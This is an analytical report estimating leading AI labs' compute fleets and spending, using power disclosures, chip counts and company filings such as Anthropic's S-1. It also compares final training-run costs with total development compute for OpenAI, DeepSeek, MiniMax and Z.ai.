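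Price is becoming a bigger problem for the spending method. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, at around $4.50 an hour each. Long contracts typically cost $1.30 to $1.60 an hour in August 2025. Applying that older price to Google's payments would give about three times as many chips as Google is getting. Even audited figures for a lab's spending wouldn't remove this error.

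### The other four labs

Anthropic has published no comparable power series, so the estimate for the end of 2025 rests on a memo OpenAI sent to its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. In the memo, OpenAI argued that its compute lead was widening (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). It therefore had a reason to choose a low figure, and it may not have had good information about a competitor's contracts. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that about half of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100-equivalents per megawatt than the Nvidia chips and TPUs Anthropic also rents. At a blended 865 H100-equivalents per MW, Anthropic's estimated compute is 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

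Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet than the published estimate. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, while the 1.4 GW figure for its power is about 75% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic had paid OpenAI's prices and added capacity at the same pace through the year, its spending would correspond to roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the published interval. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for TPUs and Trainium chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. The two figures may also count different things.

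Anthropic's own statements fit the higher estimate better. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips. The power model implies about 820,000 at the end of 2025, which is plausible for a fleet that was still growing. Those 820,000 chips alone would equal about 540,000 H100s, and Anthropic also rented many TPUs and Nvidia chips.

The estimate of growth is much less reliable than the estimate of the level. Epoch AI had no power figure for 2024, so it used spending, which was running at $3.58 billion a year at the end of December. At $1.95 an hour each, that pays for 209,000 H100-equivalents. Growth from there to 1.19 million is 5.7 times in a year. But this compares an estimate based on spending with one based on power, and the two methods disagree. Using the rough spending-based estimate of 700,000 for the end of 2025 gives growth of about 3.3 times.

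For Google DeepMind, the parent's chips are easier to estimate than the lab's share of them. Of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents, about 3.4 million were probably running at the end of 2025. Google's chief financial officer has stated that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, without specifying whether that meant power, dollars or computing speed. DeepMind's models use part of that half, because Google sells them to businesses through the cloud, and part of the other half:

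DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

The 35% and 57% are largely guesses, with ranges of 20% to 60% and 40% to 80%. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If that is right, training DeepMind's models and serving them to consumers could together use up everything outside the cloud business, leaving little for advertising, search and other internal work. Epoch AI had even less evidence for 2024 and called its range for DeepMind's share "a fairly unprincipled guess".

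Meta poses the same difficulty, because it had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running but used many of them to select the posts and advertisements that users see. The model assigns about half of the total to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33% to 80%, based on SemiAnalysis's estimates, analysts' remarks on a podcast and Meta's statement that most of its 2025 capital expenditure would go to its core business. It also raises the lab's share from 45% in 2024 to 52% in 2025, because Meta turned sharply toward frontier AI that year. Over the year, the running fleet grew by a factor of about 3.1 and the lab's estimated compute by a factor of 4.0, so a good part of the lab's estimated growth comes from the assumed rise in its share and from an estimate of newly rented capacity.

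SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips its two Colossus data centers hold. The remaining uncertainty is about when each phase came online and how much cloud capacity the lab rented elsewhere.

The table gives the results for all five labs in thousands of H100-equivalents. The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

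| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 | 1,743 | 1,251 to 2,185 | 1.7 | Its own power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,583 | 1,008 to 2,549 | 2.5 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 842 to 1,717 | 2.0 | OpenAI's memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 996 | 606 to 1,638 | 2.7 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
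| SpaceXAI | 203 | 615 | 551 to 700 | 1.3 | Chip counts at two data centers |

The documentation gives a slightly different figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The ranking at the top is uncertain because the intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost entirely. The intervals reflect the analysts' uncertainty about their inputs, so they would be too narrow if, for example, Google gave DeepMind a share of its chips outside the range the analysts considered.

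### What capacity figures leave out

H100-equivalents are calculated from chips' rated speed, so they don't reflect improvements in a lab's software. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that one of the company's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped optimize its serving software and cut serving costs by 20%. If the whole saving came from using less chip time, the same chips could do 25% more work. OpenAI's capacity in H100-equivalents would not change, so a study that relied on this measure would miss a gain that AI helped produce.

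The figures also measure how much compute a lab could use, because Epoch AI does not estimate how much capacity sits idle. They do not separate compute used for research from compute used for serving models to users, and estimating that split is a further step that adds its own errors.

Compute that cloud companies use to serve the labs' models makes OpenAI and Anthropic hard to compare. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and until 2026 OpenAI received a fifth of the revenue without paying for the compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Anthropic's models for their customers, but Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue. The dataset follows each company's accounting, so it includes this compute for Anthropic and probably leaves it out for OpenAI. The compute makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. Including Microsoft's might have raised OpenAI's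 total by up to 25%, and Epoch AI earlier gave 50% as an upper bound.

Anthropic's compute capacity is 68% of OpenAI's in the published totals. The ratio falls to about 61% if both totals exclude the chips that cloud partners use to serve the labs' models, and to 55% if both include them, with Microsoft's part at 25%. Excluding these chips suits an attribution study better, because a lab may not be able to move them to research.

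OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well above its average for the year. That average was 1.06 million if OpenAI added the same amount every month, or 0.90 million if its capacity grew by the same percentage every month. A late surge would make it lower still. Capacity can also change hands partway through a year. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX. A count at the end of 2026 would include those chips in Anthropic's total, although SpaceXAI could use them for the first months of the year.

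## What company accounts reveal about spending

To estimate a lab's compute from its spending, an analyst needs to know its compute bill. Until late 2026, figures for the leading American labs came mostly from press reports of private documents. Then Anthropic prepared to sell shares on the stock market, and US law required it to publish its accounts, which let outsiders check the press figures against the company's own.

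### One data center in two sets of accounts

Capital expenditure is money a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. The company spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the assets, and each year's charge is called depreciation. A lab that rents computing capacity records the expense as the capacity becomes available. Until then, the contract is only a commitment to pay.

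Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data center, with $2 billion going to the building and $8 billion to chips and servers. It depreciates the building over 20 years and the chips and servers over five, so its yearly depreciation is $0.1 billion + $1.6 billion = $1.7 billion. A lab rents the whole site for five years at $3 billion a year.

| Period | Owner's capital expenditure | Owner's depreciation | Lab's compute expense (owner's revenue) | Lab's remaining commitment |
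|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of construction | $10bn | 0 | 0 | $15bn |
| First year of use | 0 | $1.7bn | $3bn | $12bn |
| Each of the next four years | 0 | $1.7bn | $3bn | Falls by $3bn a year |

The owner recovers its $10 billion from the lab's rent. Adding the owner's capital expenditure to the lab's compute expense therefore counts the machines twice and gives $25 billion over the six years. Adding the chip maker's revenue would count the chips a third time. For an attribution study, the lab's compute expense is the best of these figures, because it is recorded in the years when the lab uses the chips.

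A lab that owns its chips looks cheaper to run than one that rents them. If electricity and staff cost $0.4 billion a year, an owner would record about $2.1 billion a year for chips that cost a renter $3 billion. Depreciation also depends on how long the owner expects the chips to last. Assuming a life of six years rather than five would cut the yearly depreciation charge from $1.6 billion to $1.33 billion without changing the amount of compute.

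Anthropic, for example, rents computing capacity from SpaceX at the two Colossus sites. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in which Cape Fear Advisors pieces together Anthropic's finances from other companies' filings, cites SpaceX's prospectus for the terms. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. The $15 billion a year is revenue for SpaceX and compute expense for Anthropic. An analyst who counted all of SpaceX's capital expenditure on Colossus as investment in its own lab, SpaceXAI, would credit that lab with chips that Anthropic uses.

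Capital expenditure figures can also leave out the chips. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, an early draft of the prospectus put the first two clusters at Colossus II at $2.7 million per megawatt, and SpaceX could earn back its investment in under a month. But the $2.7 million almost certainly covers only the building and its power and cooling equipment, because a megawatt supports about 480 Blackwell chips, which would cost $16 million to $23 million at Epoch AI's estimated prices.

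Some of Anthropic's other chips belong to neither a cloud company nor a lab. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a company called AI XPV Platform, which can borrow $34.5 billion to buy racks of Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the full sum is announced well before all the chips are working. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom called the beneficiary "a customer" in its regulatory filing, although its press release named Anthropic.

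Equipment leases will make Anthropic's accounts harder to compare over time. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that the company used to buy mostly cloud services, which it expensed as capacity became available. It now has $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom and accounts for them more like investments, spreading their cost over time. If they qualify as finance leases under US accounting rules, part of each payment will count as interest, outside operating costs. Anthropic's reported compute expense could then grow more slowly than its compute.

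### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came out on October 26 with results through June. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results a week later. Compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025.

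Subtraction gives the figures for most of the other quarters. The calculation starts from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the prospectus, which reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Expense per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38bn | $0.94bn | $2.51 |
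| Q2 2025 | $0.79bn | $1.39bn | $1.77 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | $2.05bn | $1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04bn | Probably $2.05bn to $3.39bn | $1.00 to $1.66 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | $3.39bn | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | $5.56bn | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | $0.58 |

The range for the fourth quarter of 2025 assumes that spending rose every quarter. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the bill grew 4.8-fold.

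An attribution study needs only the part of this bill that paid for development, but the bill combines serving with other uses of compute. Sacra warns that comparing it with revenue doesn't give a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. The total still sets an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on compute for serving. Press reports put Anthropic's gross margin for 2025 at 40%. At that margin, serving customers in the first half of 2026 would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the entire compute bill. If the whole bill had gone to serving, the margin on serving compute would have been at least 45%, and any spending on development would make it higher.

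Anthropic's margin was probably much higher. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, which discusses the prospectus, puts it at 85%. If that was the margin on serving compute in the first half of 2026, serving cost $2.4 billion, and the other $6.5 billion went to development, internal model use and everything else. At a 70% margin, the remainder would be $4.1 billion. Press reports put training costs for all of 2025 at $4.1 billion, an average of $2.05 billion per half-year. Spending on non-serving compute in the first half of 2026 could therefore have been 2 times that average at a 70% margin, or 3.2 times at 85%.

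The accounts also show that compute made up 53% of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026, down from about 70% a year earlier. Those costs were $17.0 billion, calculated by adding the operating loss to revenue. The compute shares can't serve as the weights in an attribution study, because the costs include sales and other work unrelated to research. Timing is also a problem for any weight based on a lab's budget. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its spending in a given quarter partly reflects what managers expected more than a year earlier.

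Anthropic's "adjusted" results leave out stock-based pay and non-cash donations, so comparing them with its actual results gives a rough estimate of stock pay. In the third quarter, the adjusted profit was about $2.5 billion, a 15% margin, while the actual operating loss was $0.57 billion. About $2 billion of the $3.1 billion difference came from matching employees' donations with company shares, which leaves at most about $1.1 billion for stock pay. That figure covers all staff, not just researchers. Excluding compute, donations and stock pay, the quarter's operating costs were about $4.5 billion, only part of which was cash salaries.

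The largest numbers in the coverage are commitments, and they changed from week to week:

- Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported $518 billion from a draft in September.
- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a higher figure in October.
- Parekh added up deals with each supplier and got about $800 billion.
- The amended filing put purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

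Some of the increase came from new or larger contracts. The commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. The totals also cover different things, since the last one includes short-term commitments and leases that haven't started. About half of the full $895.4 billion falls due after 2030, and the total is almost no help in estimating the compute Anthropic has now. Only $69.8 billion is due in the year after September 2026, which is about 1.8 times the third quarter's compute bill at an annual rate. That part is a useful guide to near-term growth.

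### Checking the press figures

Epoch AI's dataset on AI companies includes a series on annual compute expense, which excludes capital expenditure. Most entries are cloud bills from company statements or from news reports, which often rely on insiders or leaked documents. In principle, the series could also cover labs that own data centers, by adding depreciation to running costs. Epoch AI labels entries "Confident" or "Likely" according to the source and how specific the report is. The labels don't give a margin of error, so an analyst still has to judge how far off a number could be. Epoch AI cautions that no single entry is completely reliable, partly because companies account for costs differently.

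For Anthropic, the press-based figures were about $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. The 2025 figure combines $4.1 billion for training, as reported by The Information, with $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch AI estimated the inference spending from The Information's report of a 40% gross margin on expected revenue of $4.5 billion, and called its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

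The 2025 total is close to what Anthropic's own figures imply. Its figure for the first nine months is $4.38 billion, and a fourth quarter of $2.05 billion to $3.39 billion would bring the year to between $6.4 billion and $7.8 billion. The press estimate of revenue was also close, about 2% below the reported $4.585 billion. These figures don't confirm the split between training and inference, because errors in the two parts could cancel out.

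The quarterly figures also help explain why Anthropic's spending seemed too low for its reported 1.4 gigawatts of power. If the press total for 2025 is right, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter and $3.4 billion in the quarter after. At the turn of the year it was therefore spending at a rate of about $11.5 billion a year, well above the 2025 total of $6.8 billion. At the $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-hour typical of long contracts in August 2025, this would pay for 0.8 to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. That is above the rough spending-based estimate of 700,000 and overlaps the lower end of Epoch AI's published range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. A late increase in capacity probably explains much of the disagreement between the estimates, although some of the money must have paid for things other than AI chips.

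The press figure of $2.5 billion for 2024 looks less reliable. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and about $940 million in the first quarter of 2025. Steady growth between those points would put 2024 at about $1.7 billion. To reach $2.5 billion, spending would have had to jump early in 2024 and then grow slowly, just before it started to rise by 47% a quarter. This is possible, since Anthropic's growth has been uneven, and the press figure may also have included other costs.

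Spending grew by a factor of 2.7 in 2025 if the 2024 total was $2.5 billion, and by a factor of 4 if it was $1.7 billion. If experimental compute grew in step with spending and had a weight of 0.6, it would contribute 0.60 to the growth of research output in the first case and 0.83 in the second. The difference of 0.23 is almost as large as the residual of 0.28 in the worked example of a hypothetical lab.

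### OpenAI and the big technology companies

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to a summary by Cape Fear Advisors, the company had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It paid Microsoft about $17 billion, close to half of its costs.

That is near the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute, but the two amounts only partly overlap. OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue and rented chips from other companies. A payment to a supplier does not show what the compute was used for.

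Net losses are a poor guide to spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's net loss in 2025 was $60.4 billion, nearly three times its operating loss. Anthropic's was $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but its operating loss was only $1.3 billion. Most of the difference came from financing contracts that will convert into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed investors became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

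Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon together own much of the world's AI compute. They publish their capital expenditure every quarter, but nobody can confidently divide those totals among labs. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and Meta's includes the chips that run its social networks. Microsoft uses its data centers for OpenAI's work, its own products and thousands of cloud customers.

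Alphabet's case is the most complicated, because its cloud customers include DeepMind's rival Anthropic. DeepMind's share of Alphabet's investment in AI hardware could be as low as 30% or as high as 70% if both of Epoch AI's guesses about the lab's use of Google's compute err in the same direction. Alphabet also uses chips it doesn't own, such as the GPUs it rents from SpaceX, which count as SpaceX's capital expenditure.

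The cloud companies' filings rarely separate these uses. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google's cloud deal with Anthropic appears only inside a backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars, while Amazon's filing refers to an "amended commercial arrangement". *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it has paid each of them, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. As the three companies build data centers to meet these contracts, their capital expenditure will already include part of Anthropic's future compute expense.

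### From dollars to chip-hours

An analyst can turn a lab's bill into an amount of compute with a simple formula:

chip-hours = (compute expense × share spent on AI chips + compute paid for with credits) ÷ average price per chip-hour

The expense here is what the lab pays after credits. Dividing the chip-hours by the hours in the period gives the average number of chips available. Labs rarely disclose any input except the expense, and price usually causes the largest error.

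The number of chips implied by Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 depends heavily on the assumed price. If the whole $9.86 billion went on chips at $1.50 per H100-hour, it paid for an average of 3.0 million H100-equivalents over the quarter's 2,208 hours. At $4.50, roughly what Google agreed to pay SpaceX, it paid for 1.0 million. Neither price fits the whole bill. The amended filing, as quoted by Rijo, attributes the quarter's operating loss mainly to donation matching and to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year contracts. Applying the higher price to that $5.0 billion and the lower one to the rest gives about 2.0 million.

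The SpaceX contract may be a large part of the short-term spending, since it costs $3.75 billion a quarter and Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice. Its price per chip is also unclear. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so if Anthropic has the whole site, the price can't be much above $6.10 an hour per H100-equivalent, and any additional capacity at Colossus II would lower it. The contract would cover about 380,000 H100-equivalents at Google's price, or 1.1 million at $1.50 an hour, which is nearly twice SpaceXAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

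A change in the mix of contracts can distort estimates of compute growth even more than estimates of the amount of compute. Anthropic's bill rose 77% from the second quarter to the third. The table shows how much its compute would have grown under different price premiums for short-term contracts, assuming it paid multi-year prices for all its compute in the second quarter.

| Short-term price relative to multi-year price | Growth in compute from Q2 to Q3 2026 |
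|---|---|
| Same | 77% |
| 1.5 times | 47% |
| 2 times | 32% |
| 3 times | 17% |

If Anthropic was already buying some expensive compute in the second quarter, its compute grew more than the lower rows suggest. Even so, an analyst who used dollars to measure compute could have overestimated the quarter's growth by several times.

Falling prices have the opposite effect on growth estimates. Long contracts complicate the correction because they fix a price for years while the market price changes. Suppose a lab rents half its chips on an old contract at $2.00 an hour and half on a new one at the current market price of $1.50. It pays $1.75 on average, so an analyst who divides its bill by the market price will count 17% too many chips. In 2026, when short-term compute cost more than older contracts, the same method would have counted too few.

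Discounts are hard to see from outside because suppliers are often also investors. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. It has also offered a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Anthropic can draw on it by issuing more notes or, after listing, shares. A supplier that gains from the lab's rising value may accept a lower price for chips, or charge full price and help the lab pay. Cloud credits can also obscure how much compute a lab uses. If an investor contributes $1 billion in credits and the lab pays another $1 billion in cash, a press report of the lab's cash spending would miss half of its compute.

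Even an exact count of chip-hours would include any idle chips. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that pays for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. They note that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or how much is in use.

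## Final training runs and the research compute behind them

Anthropic's accounts report all its compute on one line, while most estimates for single models cover only the final training run. Those estimates leave out experimental compute, which no leading lab publishes year by year. Outsiders can estimate it by subtracting the compute used in final runs from a lab's development compute. Both figures are rough, and readers often mistake one for the other, most famously with DeepSeek.

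### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion act on each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the training cost by multiplying the total hours the chips worked by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips.

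| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining used 2,048 chips for just under two months, and the chip-hours are consistent with the model's size. The six-times rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 35% of what the chips could have done in that time at their rated 16-bit speed. That share is plausible for a run that did much of its arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format.

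The report states directly below the sum that it leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation removes or changes one part of a design to find out how much it matters.) The $5.576 million is therefore the cost of a final training run, priced as if DeepSeek had rented the chips. The table lists only $10,000 for post-training, partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model in the R1 series. The table has no separate entry for training that model.

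In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in Nature that training R1 cost $294,000 on 512 H800 chips, according to CTV News. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on all 512 chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* points out that this figure excludes V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. Adding the two gives about $5.9 million, excluding the cost of experiments. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used older A100 chips on a smaller prototype while preparing for R1.

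### Estimates of DeepSeek's whole outlay

When DeepSeek's models drew wide attention in January 2025, many people took $5.6 million as the price of nearly matching the American labs, and investors sold technology shares. In response, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated the whole company's chips and spending in *DeepSeek Debates*, published by SemiAnalysis. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, and put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were confident that the company had spent more than $500 million on GPUs.

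These figures come from the firm's own model of chip supply. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two use them for trading and serving customers as well as for training and experiments. The count of 50,000 includes about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which leaves some 30,000 H20s, a chip with about 15% of the H100's rated speed. The whole fleet would be equivalent to about 24,500 H100s.

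The $5.576 million for V3's final run is 0.2% of the $2.5 billion total, but that total covers several years of costs for two companies. Chip time is a fairer basis for comparison. Ten thousand H800s provide 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and V3's final run used 3% of that. If High-Flyer and DeepSeek's customers used half of those hours, the run used 6% of the rest.

Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure "wrong" as a training cost. They also said it covered only pretraining, although DeepSeek's sum includes the later stages. An independent check supports the view that the figure was accurate for what DeepSeek said it measured. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate from V3's size and design that training took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, which is 10% fewer chip-hours than DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate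 of $2.9 million is half of DeepSeek's because it assumes a price of about $1.16 per chip-hour, while DeepSeek assumed a higher one.

The two sides were mostly describing different quantities. To judge how efficiently DeepSeek trains, one can compare V3's 2.8 million chip-hours with another lab's final run. Comparing that figure with an American lab's annual budget makes DeepSeek look hundreds of times more efficient than it was.

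Small academic projects have the same gap, and occasionally a paper gives both numbers. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a transformer variant, reports 3,700 chip-hours for its main published results and another 7,000 for exploratory experiments that it left out. Its most expensive single run took 620 chip-hours, 6% of the project's total.

DeepSeek's later disclosures are less detailed. The abstract and introduction of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give sizes and token counts for two models but no chip-hours or cost. By the six-times rule, pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the larger V4-Pro (49 billion active parameters, 33 trillion tokens) and 2.5 × 10^24 for V4-Flash. If DeepSeek's chips had run at the same speed and price as those used for V3, the two runs would have cost about $16 million and $4 million. These cost estimates are uncertain because Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek said it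 used Huawei's Ascend processors to train V4, and neither their speed in practice nor their price is public.

DeepSeek's fundraising gives a better sense of its ambitions. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* puts DeepSeek's October 2026 round at nearly $16 billion, almost 3,000 times the reported cost of V3. Before the round closed, Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reported that the money was for training, computing infrastructure and hiring, with computing power as the priority. Because the money will pay for future capacity, the size of the round can't be used to estimate what V4 cost.

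### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI is the only leading American lab for which analysts have compared total spending on development compute with the cost of final training runs. Epoch AI took the total from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion was one year's share of a larger outlay.

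Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI spread the cost of research over two years, which would make the outlay $2 billion. It then combined research with training, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them, and got $5 billion of development compute. Adding inference gives $6.8 billion. Estimates of OpenAI's chip fleet use the same total as its 2024 cloud bill, so they also depend on the guess about amortization.

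The table shows how the result changes with the guess, holding the cost of final runs at $480 million, Epoch AI's central estimate.

| Assumed amortization period | Research outlay | Development compute | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1bn | $4bn | 12% |
| 2 years | $2bn | $5bn | 9.6% |
| 4 years | $4bn | $7bn | 7% |

If part of the $1 billion charge was for research compute bought in 2023, spending in 2024 was lower than the table implies. The documents also included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI thought the overall level was about right because OpenAI had revenue of around $3.7 billion and was widely reported to be losing a lot of money.

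For the final runs, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. It left out "derisking" runs, the trials that a lab carries out before committing to a large run. One model, GPT-4.5, accounts for most of the cost. Epoch AI estimated it from the hardware:

- 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona
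- 90 to 165 days of training
- $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour

At the geometric midpoint of each range, the run uses about 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12 per chip-hour, which comes to $390 million. The cost ranges from $130 million with every input at its low end to $1.2 billion with every input at its high end, and even the high figure is only 24% of $5 billion.

The other models were cheaper, but some of the compute estimates span very wide ranges. Epoch AI put GPT-4o at 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The middle of that range would cost roughly $31 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization. For the video model Sora Turbo, the top of the range is 100 times the bottom. For the o-series reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training used 1% to 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on.

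Without GPT-4.5, the final runs would have cost about $90 million, or 2% of the year's development compute. A single large run can therefore raise the share a lab spends on final runs from 2% to 10% in the year it falls.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

To list in Hong Kong in January 2026, two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish prospectuses that state how much they spent on compute for research and development. MiniMax makes language and video models, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM language models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those totals with estimated costs for the companies' released models.

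| Company | Spending period | Development compute | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Denain and Wu matched each period's spending to the models that came out one quarter later. They took most of the operation counts from Epoch AI's model database and converted them to dollars:

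cost = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost estimates assume H800s at 15% to 35% utilization in pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP could then cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Each draw in the simulation applied one utilization rate and one price to all the models, so a wrong assumption shifts every cost in the same direction instead of averaging out.

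Reinforcement learning makes the conversion harder because chips spend much of this stage generating text, which uses only a small fraction of their rated speed. The article gives a utilization of 5% to 20% for this stage, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%. The same number of operations would cost about three times as much at the geometric midpoint of the appendix's range as at that of the article's.

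The largest uncertainty about MiniMax is how much compute its video model Hailuo 02 took, since the company disclosed too little to pin it down. Denain and Wu put the cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They found this reasonable because the Hailuo products brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers final runs' share of development compute to about 12%, with an interval of 6% to 24%. That understates the share for the remaining models, because the total still includes research on video. If every model, including Hailuo 02, cost as much as the top of its range, final runs would take about 60% of MiniMax's development compute. That is unlikely, but MiniMax is clearly the weakest of the three cases for the claim that final runs are a minority.

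Company accounts are better evidence for the totals than leaked slides, but they also have problems. Z.ai's figure covers fees to outside compute providers and omits the cost of hardware the company owns, so the true share is probably a little below 12%. For MiniMax, two figures drawn from the prospectus conflict. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts development compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for a twelve-month period that includes those nine months. Unless MiniMax spent nothing in late 2024, one of the two figures is assigned to the wrong period or uses a different definition. If the nine-month figure is right, the twelve-month total was higher than Denain and Wu's figure and the share was lower than 22.6%.

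Z.ai's spending grew so fast that moving the period by a quarter would change the total a great deal. The same breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of the $216 million total for the half-year before and implies growth of 5.5 times in six months. The right period is unclear because nobody outside the company knows how long before release it paid for the work on each model.

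All three figures are shares of spending. Experiments often use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and while researchers fix failures. If final runs take 10% of the money at 40% utilization and experiments take the rest at 20%, final runs perform about 18% of the operations.

### Development and serving in 2025

Several labs' 2025 spending can be split between development and serving, which is useful, though less detailed than would be ideal for an attribution study. Epoch AI concluded from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two, which puts each at about $8 billion of the reported $16.3 billion.

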